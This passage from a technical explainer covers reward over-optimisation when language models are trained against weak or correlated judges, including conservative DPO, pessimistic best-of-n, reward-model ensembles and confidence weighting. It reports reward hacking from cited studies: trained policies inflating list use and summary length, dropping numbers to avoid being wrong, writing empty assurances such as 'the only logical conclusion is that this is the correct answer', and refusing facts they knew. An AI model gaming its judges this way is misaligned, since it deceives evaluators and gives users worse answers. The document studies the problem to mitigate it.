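2. For a fixed reward function, the best policy is the KL solution, and the maximum of average score minus penalty is β × ln Z.
3. As in DPO, a response's score equals β times its gain in log-probability plus β × ln Z. Substituting this for the baseline's scores cancels ln Z.

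What remains, apart from a constant, is:

loss = DPO loss + η × β × average of (−ln policy probability of the baseline response)

The second term is ordinary imitation training. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline, so the method amounts to DPO plus some imitation training on those responses.

The imitation term also helps with responses that no label covers. In Liu and colleagues' smallest example, one label marks response a as better than response b, and no label covers c, the worst response. A policy can minimise DPO's loss and still give c half the time, but the imitation term is lowest when the policy always gives a. Changing β in DPO only rescales each pair's update, while the imitation term changes the update's direction. This counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses in a pair.

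The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with η at 0.005. GPT-4 compared their responses with those of DPO models on 150 prompts, and the new method won 56% of the comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. The margin of error was about 8 percentage points, so the methods may be equally good. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, the new method scored 7.38 against DPO's 7.28 for one model and 7.92 against 7.69 for the other. The preferred responses also kept a higher probability during training, but this is weak evidence of better quality because the added term directly rewards it.

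Huang and colleagues (2024) also dispute the theory. The first step above holds if, for example, averaging two permitted reward functions always gives another permitted one. Neural networks of a fixed size don't have this property, and Huang and colleagues construct a case where it is missing and DPO with an imitation term fails.

The imitation term can also teach the policy a weak judge's mistakes, because the "preferred" responses are the ones the judge chose. If the judge prefers the wrong answer, 398, to the correct answer, 408, for 17 × 24, the imitation term trains the policy to write 398. Liu and colleagues note that the starting model's own responses can serve as the baseline instead. This would avoid copying the judge's choices but would hold the policy closer to its starting point.

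### Pessimism when choosing among samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty without any training. They begin with a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a target policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with true quality between 0 and 1, it is:

C/n + ε × √n

As n grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second rises because the judge has more chances to be badly wrong. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.03 for n = 10, 0.20 for n = 100 and 1.00 for n = 10,000. The single parameter n controls both the search for good responses and the exposure to the judge's errors.

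Their method separates the two. It draws n responses and finds the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) equals 1. It then randomly picks one of the responses that score above λ, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.37, and the method picks the top response 67% of the time, the second 29% and the third 4%, whereas best-of-n would always pick the top one.

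Increasing the number of samples, n, now only makes the selection follow the chi-squared solution more accurately. The guaranteed quality no longer falls as n grows, although actual quality can still drop towards that guarantee if it starts above it. The method needs a number of samples roughly proportional to R/β, where R is the largest possible reward, while imitating the KL solution in the same way could take about e^(R/β) samples.

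Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, best-of-n with 8,192 samples lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did slightly better. Many of the differences across the three benchmarks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers reported its results at the best β but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

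### How the useful distance depends on the data

More comparisons should make a reward model accurate over a wider range of responses, which would justify letting the trained model move further from its starting point. In Liu and colleagues' theory, β is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so 100 times as many comparisons would justify a β one-tenth as large.

Aouad and colleagues scale the KL budget with log(p × M), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. When p is larger, comparisons made for one prompt reveal more about other prompts. With p = 0.01, increasing M from 10,000 to a million raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 9.2, which doubles the budget.

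The rule is hard to apply as it stands. Nobody can measure p directly, and the theory predicts how fast the budget grows but not its exact size. The tests measured the height of the quality peak, but not whether the peak moved outwards with log M. A budget in nats that suits best-of-n would be too small for PPO, which uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

The theory also assumes that mistakes in the labels are random, so having more labels from a judge with a systematic bias does not justify letting the policy move further.

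### Errors on common responses

Every penalty on distance discourages rare responses more than common ones, even when the rare ones are better. Suppose the bad response in the three-response example has a reference probability of 9.9% and the good one 0.1%, with the same scores as before. With the chi-squared penalty and β at 0.5, the model now gives the bad response 63% of the time, and average quality falls from 0.90 to 0.37. With the KL penalty at the same β, the model gives the bad response 98% of the time.

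Weak judges often make errors of this kind. In Wang's experiments, the policy could exploit its judge without producing anything unfamiliar, by making more of the mistakes it already made. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that tightening the KL limit still leaves the policy maximising a flawed reward, and recommends correcting the reward instead. It also notes that some large-scale training of reasoning models now omits the KL penalty.

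A tighter limit has its own cost, because a policy that can't move can't improve. Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that this conflict is unavoidable if the judge's average error is all that the developer knows. For any method of selecting responses, Huang and colleagues prove that there are cases in which the shortfall against a good target policy is at least:

¼ × √C × ε

If the reference model gives good responses once in 400 attempts, a policy that always gives them has a C of 400. With a typical judge error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be 0.5 or more, whichever penalty the developer chooses. For a strong model that already gives good responses once in 16 attempts, this bound falls to 0.1.

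## When do several weak judges do better than one?

Several weak judges do better than one when they make different mistakes. Averaging their scores, or taking a majority vote, cancels most of the errors that only one judge makes but keeps the errors they all make. Training a policy against such a group, which researchers call an ensemble, usually delays or reduces over-optimisation but rarely prevents it, because judges built from similar data and models share many of their errors.

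### Independent and correlated errors

Suppose five judges each label 70% of pairs correctly and make their errors independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. Voting helps only on questions that each judge usually gets right. If each judge is right 40% of the time on some kind of question, a majority of five independent judges is right only 32% of the time.

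Now suppose the same five judges share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 15% of pairs. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, because they make fewer errors on the other pairs. The majority is right 81% of the time, almost as often as before, but adding more judges with the same misconception cannot raise this above 85%. The misconception causes half of a single judge's errors and about four-fifths of the majority's. Voting removes most of the random errors, so the remaining errors are mostly systematic, and a policy can learn those.

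For judges that give scores, suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of N scores then has a variance of:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.6 for five judges and never falls below 0.5, however many there are. Dividing 1 by the variance gives the number of independent judges that would do as well. Here, five judges do as well as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never do better than two independent ones.

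Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine language-model judges overlapped on 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the shared errors, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the correct answer for only 16.5% of items.

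### Why optimisation favours the shared error

Selecting high-scoring responses changes which errors matter. In this example, the judges score 1,000 responses. Quality and each judge's error are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between judges. Each judge's error is then the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that judge, each with a variance of 0.5. The table shows the averages for the response with the highest mean score.

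| Judges | True quality | Shared error | Judge-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.56 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 2.62 | 1.31 | 0.07 |
| No limit | 2.65 | 1.32 | 0.00 |

Adding judges improves the selected response, but it also raises the shared error in that response's score, because with less judge-specific noise, selection depends more on the rest of the score, including that error. With five fully independent judges, the selected response would have had a quality of 2.96.

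In reinforcement learning, the same selection happens at every step. A response that fools only one of five judges earns a fifth of the undeserved reward it would earn by fooling all five, so training more strongly reinforces responses that fool every judge. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for large ensembles. The trained policy approaches the one that training on the gold standard would have produced if the judges' errors average out to zero, but if the judges share a bias, it approaches the policy that is best according to their biased average.

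### Combining the scores

Most experiments use one of three rules. The mean treats all the scores equally. The lowest score lets any one judge veto a response. The penalised mean subtracts a multiple of the variance between judges:

penalised score = mean − λ × variance

The table applies the rules, with λ = 0.5, to four invented responses scored by five judges.

| Response | True quality | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalised |
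|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one judge | 1 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | −0.68 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 1 | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |
| Excellent, underrated by one judge | 3 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.68 |

When the choice is between the good response and the one that a single judge overrates, choosing by the mean score selects the bad response, because that judge's 7 raises its mean above the good response's despite four low scores. Choosing by the lowest score, or by the mean with a penalty for disagreement, selects the good response. Neither method helps when all five judges overrate a response, because the judges agree and none of them gives it a low score.

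However, these two cautious rules rank the excellent response below the merely good one because one judge scored it 0, whereas the mean ranks the excellent response higher.

Taking the lowest score also requires the judges to use the same scale. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, so one reward model may score every response to a prompt 10 points higher than another does. This doesn't affect which response has the highest mean score, but the higher-scoring model would never supply the lowest score, so its scores would be ignored. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a small term to the reward-model loss that keeps the two scores in each training pair centred on zero.

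### The first test of reward-model ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the three rules in an open-source version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, to match the rate at which human annotators disagree. They then trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only its order and the random starting values of the final layer.

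The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, combining the reward models' scores by taking the lowest score or the penalised mean showed no over-optimisation, but taking the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules still ended with higher gold scores than single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

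The rule for combining reward models' scores mattered more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. Coste and colleagues compared each final policy with policies optimised against one reward model, using noisy labels and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. Under best-of-n, the mean won 72.3% of comparisons and the penalised mean won 73.8%. Under PPO, the mean won 56.2% and the penalised mean won 63.1%. With the smallest reward models, of 7 million parameters, the mean gave almost no advantage under PPO (50.8%), while the penalised mean won 59.0%.

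The variance between the reward models' scores suggests why. When PPO maximised the mean score of the models trained on noisy labels, the variance of their scores for the policy's responses grew about 2.5-fold during training, so the policy was moving towards responses that only some of the models overrated. When PPO maximised the penalised mean instead, the variance grew by only about 20%.

Under PPO, the conservative objectives didn't stop over-optimisation without a KL penalty, but a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the gold score. An ensemble can therefore let a policy move further from its starting point before quality falls.

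Validation loss did not predict which of the five reward models was safe to use alone. Best-of-n didn't over-optimise against the one with the highest loss, but it did against some with lower losses. This supports using an ensemble even when one good judge would be enough, because the developer may not be able to tell which judge that is. Adding a fifth judge to the first four brought little further benefit.

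### Different pretraining helps more

Coste and colleagues built all five judges from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether sharing a pretrained model limits an ensemble. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

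The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which response was best. When two models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they didn't.

The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat the starting policy's summary, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble had five reward models of the largest size. A single model of that size averaged 85.3%.

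| Rule | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Giving the judges different pretraining improved the result more than any choice of rule for combining their scores did. The plain mean did best here, whereas Coste and colleagues had found it the least safe. On summaries, the cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models, which suggests that they are most useful when individual judges are noisy.

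Under reinforcement learning, the difference was larger with weak judges. On a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The evaluator's average score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble that shared pretraining. An ensemble of models with different pretraining reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it, as the score still fell from 1.75 to 1.22.

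These scores may overstate how well the ensembles did, because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the judges. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a prompted PaLM 2 model as the evaluator instead, ensembles again did better, but there were more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with a single judge. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output layers and treats them as three judges. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this also avoided much of the over-optimisation seen with ordinary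 PPO. Both methods lose the diversity that comes from different pretraining.

### Exploits that every judge accepts

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for exploits that remained even with their most diverse ensembles. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data were lists. After training, lists made up roughly 50% of responses, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

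The training data contained at most a slight preference for these features, and all the judges extended it in the same way to responses unlike any they had been trained on. Disagreement among the judges gives little warning in such cases, because it tends to be high for responses near the boundary between good and bad and can be low for responses far from the training data.

The same exploit can also work on judges from different companies. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the model's own probability of answering "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued. When they repeated the run with Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models added as judges, the reward was smoother, but accuracy eventually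 collapsed again.

The rule averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, which made it stricter than an ordinary mean. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. One judge giving "Yes" a very low probability could therefore remove most of the reward. The policy still learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the judges accepted. In the runs with one judge, this included empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

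Several judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges were strict, accepting only 35% of the untrained model's answers, and were especially doubtful about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia.

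The models already knew most of these capitals. They correctly answered 12 of the training questions, but a majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of those answers. On questions they hadn't seen in training, policies trained on the vote then refused to name 85% to 95% of the former capitals they had known. Training on single judges had done similar damage. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

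### What disagreement can't detect

If judges can agree on a mistake, low disagreement isn't evidence that a score is right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. They split each judge's error into a shared part and a judge-specific part, as in the best-of-1,000 example. If the two are independent, then for N judges:

error variance of the mean = shared variance + specific variance / N

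expected disagreement = specific variance × (N − 1)/N

Shared error doesn't affect the expected disagreement between judges. Suppose there are two panels of five judges. In panel A, the error the judges share has a variance of 0.9, and each judge's own error has a variance of 0.1. In panel B, these figures are reversed. Panel A's mean has an error variance of 0.92, and its expected disagreement is 0.08. Panel B's mean has an error variance of 0.28, although its expected disagreement is nine times as large.

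Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. If all five judges give a response a score of 3, its quality may be 3, or its quality may be 1 and every judge may have overrated it by 2. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a known answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise. Rentschler and Roberts found that showing the single judge the correct answer on just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse that adding three judges had not prevented.

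The theory also limits how much damage best-of-n can do. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of K responses, and the mean's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Leaving aside any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, the expected overestimate is at most:

√(2 × v × log K)

The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most twice that. With one judge and v = 1, the limit on the overestimate is 3.72 for 1,000 responses. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6 and the limit is 2.88, the same as for one judge and 63 responses. An unlimited number of such judges would lower it only to 2.63. These limits are worst cases, and in the earlier example the actual overestimate with five judges was 1.54.

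The limit applies to a fixed number of sampled responses. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that use earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors are as small on the new responses as on the old ones. Training a policy against the judges can easily make the errors on new responses larger.

Their main experiment used five reward models as judges to choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. The answers came from a model with 360 million parameters and were correct only about 3% of the time. The researchers tested every combination of the five judges on 120 problems and checked the chosen answers against the known solutions.

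| Rule, with five judges | Chosen answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Penalised mean | 10.8% |
| Weights chosen to minimise error variance | 10.8% |

Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced how much the selected answers were overrated. The three other ways of combining the judges' scores each found one more correct answer than taking the mean did, which could easily be chance. There were too few correct answers available to detect modest differences between these methods, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer a complicated one.

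In an earlier comparison, a panel of four reward models from three families was worth only about 1.5 independent judges. That estimate depends on the gold standard, which was itself a reward model, because any mistake it makes looks like an error that all the judges share. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, a gold standard with an error variance of 1 raised the estimated variance to 1.626. Using two gold standards with independent errors brought the estimate back to 0.623.

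Independent gold standards are hard to find outside simulations. Afrin and Shihab considered two reward models for this purpose. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the models tended to rank open-ended responses in opposite orders.

### Several weak teachers for one student

Ensembles can also supply labels for a fixed training set. Cui and colleagues extended the weak-to-strong experiment of Burns and colleagues from one teacher to several. Their teachers were five language models from different developers, with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters each. They compared three designs.

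- In the plain design, the student trains on every teacher's labels, and the loss is a weighted average over the teachers.
- In joint decoding, which applies only to text generation, each teacher proposes several outputs. All the teachers score all the proposals, and the student trains on the one with the highest combined score.
- In the Bayesian design, the student learns a distribution over the labels that teachers might give, and not just a single probability for each answer.

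The Bayesian student produces a positive number, α, for each possible answer. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The predicted probability of an answer is its α divided by the total, and a larger total means that the student is more certain of that probability. For each label, the loss is:

−ln(α of the labelled answer / total α) + λ × penalty for evidence against the label

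Each teacher's label weights each answer by the teacher's confidence in it. Suppose the teachers on average give "correct" a probability of 2/3. A student with α values of 4 and 2 predicts 2/3, and so does a more certain student with values of 40 and 20. The first term of the loss is the same for both, but the penalty, averaged over the labels, is 0.34 for the smaller values and 2.27 for the larger ones. Training therefore discourages certainty when the teachers conflict.

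Cui and colleagues tested the designs on SciQ, where a 7-billion-parameter student decided whether a proposed answer to a science question was correct. The teachers were 69% to 73% accurate, and the same student model reached 89.8% when trained on true labels. The results are averages over three runs, with and without the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. FlyingSquid is an older method that estimates each teacher's accuracy from how often the teachers agree.

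| Teachers and method | PGR without confidence loss | PGR with it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, OPT-1.3B | 0.541 | 0.714 | 84.1% |
| Three, plain | 0.586 | 0.661 | 83.1% |
| Three, FlyingSquid | 0.549 | 0.631 | 82.5% |
| Three, Bayesian | 0.600 | 0.756 | 85.0% |
| Five, plain | 0.641 | 0.754 | 85.3% |
| Five, FlyingSquid | 0.643 | 0.768 | 85.5% |
| Five, Bayesian | 0.627 | 0.828 | 86.6% |

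With the confidence loss, the plain ensemble of three teachers did worse than OPT-1.3B, the single teacher with the highest PGR, but better than its members' average PGR of 0.61. The comparison with the average may be fairer, since a developer without true labels can't know which teacher is best. Pythia-1.4B was the best single teacher on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension dataset, but the worst of the five on SciQ.

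The Bayesian design helped only in combination with the confidence loss. Without that loss, it performed the same as the plain design, probably because the first term of its formula is ordinary cross-entropy on the predicted probability, so only the penalty distinguishes the two designs. Using both parts with five teachers raised PGR from the best single teacher's 0.714 to 0.828. That is a gain of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy on a test of 1,000 questions, where sampling error alone is about 1 point. The result was stronger on CosmosQA, where three teachers with the Bayesian design reached a PGR of 0.571, compared with 0.399 for the best single teacher.

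The five teachers studied by Cui and colleagues are about as useful as two independent ones, much like Kohli's nine judges. Cui and colleagues report that two teachers gave the same answer about 75% of the time and conclude that the teachers complement each other well, but independent teachers with accuracies near 71% would have agreed only 59% of the time. The observed agreement implies an error correlation of about 0.39.

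### Text generation and the conservative DPO stage

In the text-generation task, the student had to extract details from requests to a home assistant, such as the time in a request for a reminder about a meeting at 3:45 pm. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for inexact matches. The teachers scored between 0.651 and 0.680, and the ceiling was 0.748. This gap was narrow enough to make PGR unstable.

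Joint decoding was fragile. Without the confidence loss, its PGR was 0.434 with three teachers and 0.549 with four, but adding TinyLlama as the fifth reduced it to 0.037. PGR recovered to 0.452 when TinyLlama proposed outputs but didn't score them. TinyLlama was the second-best of the five teachers at the task itself, so a model that is good at a task can still be bad at judging other models' answers to it.

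The Bayesian design with five teachers and the confidence loss reached a PGR of 0.668, compared with 0.606 for the best plain version and 0.399 for the best single teacher. Part of this gain depended on how Cui and colleagues weighted the teachers, since equal weights lowered the PGR to 0.589. They set the weights according to the teachers' performance, which a developer couldn't measure without some true labels.

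Cui and colleagues then trained the best students further with conservative DPO, using pairs of the student's own outputs ranked by the five teachers. They set ε to 0.1 and β to 2. At these settings, the margin is optimal when the preferred output's gain exceeds the other's by only 1.1 nats, which triples the odds of the preferred output over the other. Most of the settings considered earlier allow much larger changes.

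Average PGR rose from 0.668 to 0.705 over three runs, and the average score rose from 0.721 to 0.724. The standard deviation of PGR between runs was several times the gain, at 0.17 before this stage and 0.19 after it. Cui and colleagues report that all three runs improved, which is slightly better evidence than the averages alone, but this would happen one time in eight if each run were equally likely to get better or worse. They didn't report a comparison with ordinary DPO, so we can't tell whether the conservative target contributed to the gain.

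## Should confident judgements count for more?

Confident judgements should count for more if the judge is right more often when it is confident. A conservative target with a single ε treats all of a judge's labels as equally likely to be wrong. Weighting instead gives some pairs, judges or tokens more influence on training. Weighting by confidence reduces the harm from mistakes the judge was unsure about, but if the judge is confidently wrong about some kind of response, the policy learns that mistake more strongly.

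### Weighting each pair by the judge's confidence

In confidence-weighted preference optimisation, Afzali and colleagues use their small reward models to weight pairs as well as label them. The gap between the two responses' scores sets the pair's weight:

weight = 2 × (sigmoid(score gap) − 0.5)

Training multiplies the pair's loss by this weight, so a pair with equal scores has no effect. A gap of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.60 and gives a weight of 0.20. A gap of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 and gives a weight of 0.91, so that pair counts about 4.6 times as much.

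The formula makes sense if the judge's probabilities are accurate. In that case, among 100 pairs with a gap of 0.4, about 60 labels are right and 40 are wrong. The weight is the difference between those two shares, about 0.2.

The table averages results over three datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, summaries of Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback. The judge with 125 million parameters labelled pairs for the OPT student, and the one with 500 million labelled pairs for the Qwen student. The percentages are win rates against the same student before preference training, as measured by a separate reward model.

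| Student | Loss | Human labels | Weak labels, unweighted | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 billion | DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT, 13 billion | IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| OPT, 13 billion | Robust DPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Robust DPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

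Weighted labels did best in 15 of the 18 combinations of student, loss and dataset. The three exceptions all used DPO, and the differences were under one percentage point. Unweighted weak labels did best for OPT on UltraFeedback and for Qwen on HH-RLHF, and human labels did best for OPT on the Reddit summaries. When GPT-4 compared the responses instead, weighted labels did best in 13 of the 18 combinations.

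Weighting often helped larger students less. On HH-RLHF, it raised the result by 7.5 points for a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters, 10.0 points at 3 billion and 3.2 points at 7 billion, but lowered it by 0.8 points at 14 billion. For the OPT students, the benefit also declined with size on the Reddit summaries, but not on HH-RLHF. Afzali and colleagues report this trend and suggest that a stronger starting model leaves less room for improvement. Larger students may also need the weights less, since Im and Li found that models with better internal representations tolerate more random errors.

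### How strong is this evidence?

Each result comes from a single training run. When Afzali and colleagues split the test prompts into three parts, the standard deviation between the parts was mostly between 1 and 5 points, which does not include any variation between runs. In their best-known result, weighted training with 20% of the human labels outperformed DPO with all of them by only 0.6 points (70.3% against 69.7%).

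The baseline is also unstable. The paper reports 71.5% for an OPT student with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human labels from HH-RLHF, but 64.4% in another experiment that appears to have the same set-up. Weighted weak labels reached 69.9%, so whether they beat human labels depends on which figure is used.

The reward model used for evaluation may favour long answers. Afzali and colleagues show a 62-word summary of a 60-word Reddit post as an example of improvement, and the reward model gave the summary a score of 5.3. Before preference training, the student's summary covered the same points in about 40 words.

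The comparison with unweighted labels also changes both the weighting and the way the small judge is trained. The unweighted labels came from Tao and Li's method, which trains the judge by DPO. Judges trained by DPO agreed with people on 54.9% of pairs on average, compared with 64.8% for judges trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Better labels could therefore account for part of the improvement.

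A comparison of weight formulas isolates the effect of the weights better, because the labelling method stayed the same. The results are averages for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

| Weight formula | Weight at a gap of 0.4 | Weight at a gap of 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × (sigmoid(gap) − 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.91 | 72.7% |
| sigmoid(gap) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 69.4% |
| gap, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 68.4% |
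| 0.2 × gap, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 70.1% |

The second formula is close to no weighting, since even a pair with equal scores keeps a weight of 0.5. The first formula did 3.3 points better, which suggests that discounting doubtful pairs helps. These are again single runs, so they are weak evidence for one exact formula over another.

Filtering is a cruder kind of weighting, in which every weight is 0 or 1. Training on only the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps beat training on all of them in all six comparisons. Continuous weights beat the better of the 30% and 40% filters by 0.6 to 10.6 points. Filtering also requires the developer to choose a threshold, and the best one varied between datasets.

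### A small weight doesn't cap the margin

A small weight slows learning from a pair, while a conservative target stops it at a set point. Suppose the judge's score gap is 0.4, so its label has a 60% chance of being right. The table compares the gradient weights under ordinary DPO, DPO with a confidence weight of 0.20, and conservative DPO with ε set to 0.40 for this pair.

| Margin | DPO | DPO with a weight of 0.20 | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.40 |
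|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.35 |

Weighted and conservative DPO start with the same gradient. If p is the judge's probability, weighting gives (2p − 1) × 0.5 and the conservative target gives 0.5 − (1 − p), both of which equal p − 0.5. Conservative DPO then stops at a margin of 0.4, which is the judge's score gap. The weighted gradient, like ordinary DPO's, never reaches zero, so the margin can grow without limit even when p is close to 0.5.

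In a short training run, slower learning leaves the margin smaller. A developer who also wants a fixed limit on the margin can apply the confidence weights to a loss that has one. Weighted IPO, for example, has a target margin of 0.5 for every pair but gives doubtful pairs less weight.

Weights have a more lasting effect when the policy treats many pairs alike, because DPO's optimal preference probability for the correct answer is then the share of the total weight on correct labels. The earlier judge that is right on only 30% of pairs with a long wrong answer and a short correct one is an example.

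| Weight on its correct labels | Weight on its wrong labels | Optimal probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.13 |

Weighting judgements by confidence can reverse a systematic error if the judge is less confident when it is wrong, but it makes the error worse if the judge is most confident then.

### Does confidence track correctness?

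Judges are usually more accurate when they are more confident. *CAMEL* (2026) measured confidence as the difference between the log-probabilities of a judge's two possible verdicts and found that accuracy rose sharply with confidence. However, it tested this on pairs from the judge's training data, where the relationship may be stronger than on new pairs.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested the relationship between confidence and accuracy on public benchmarks. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. It was right on 94.7% of the 3,744 items where its confidence was at least 0.9. On preference pairs, it was that confident in 12% to 21% of its mistakes, compared with 25% to 41% for GPT-6. A more capable judge can therefore be worse at indicating which of its verdicts are doubtful.

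JEV's confidence was less informative when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. The probability that it was less confident in a randomly chosen mistake than in a randomly chosen correct verdict (the AUC) was 0.76 in that case, compared with 0.84 when the two answers had the same style. On natural prose with no reference answer, every language-model judge in the study performed close to chance but was still confident.

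Adding more judges may not reveal confident mistakes. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which three inexpensive language-model judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

A confident judge that disagrees with a person isn't always wrong, though. Afzali and colleagues give an example in which a user asks which foods curb the appetite. The small judge preferred an answer listing salads, whole grains, beans and nuts, with a weight of 0.9995. The human annotator preferred advice about drinking water and exercising, which didn't answer the question.

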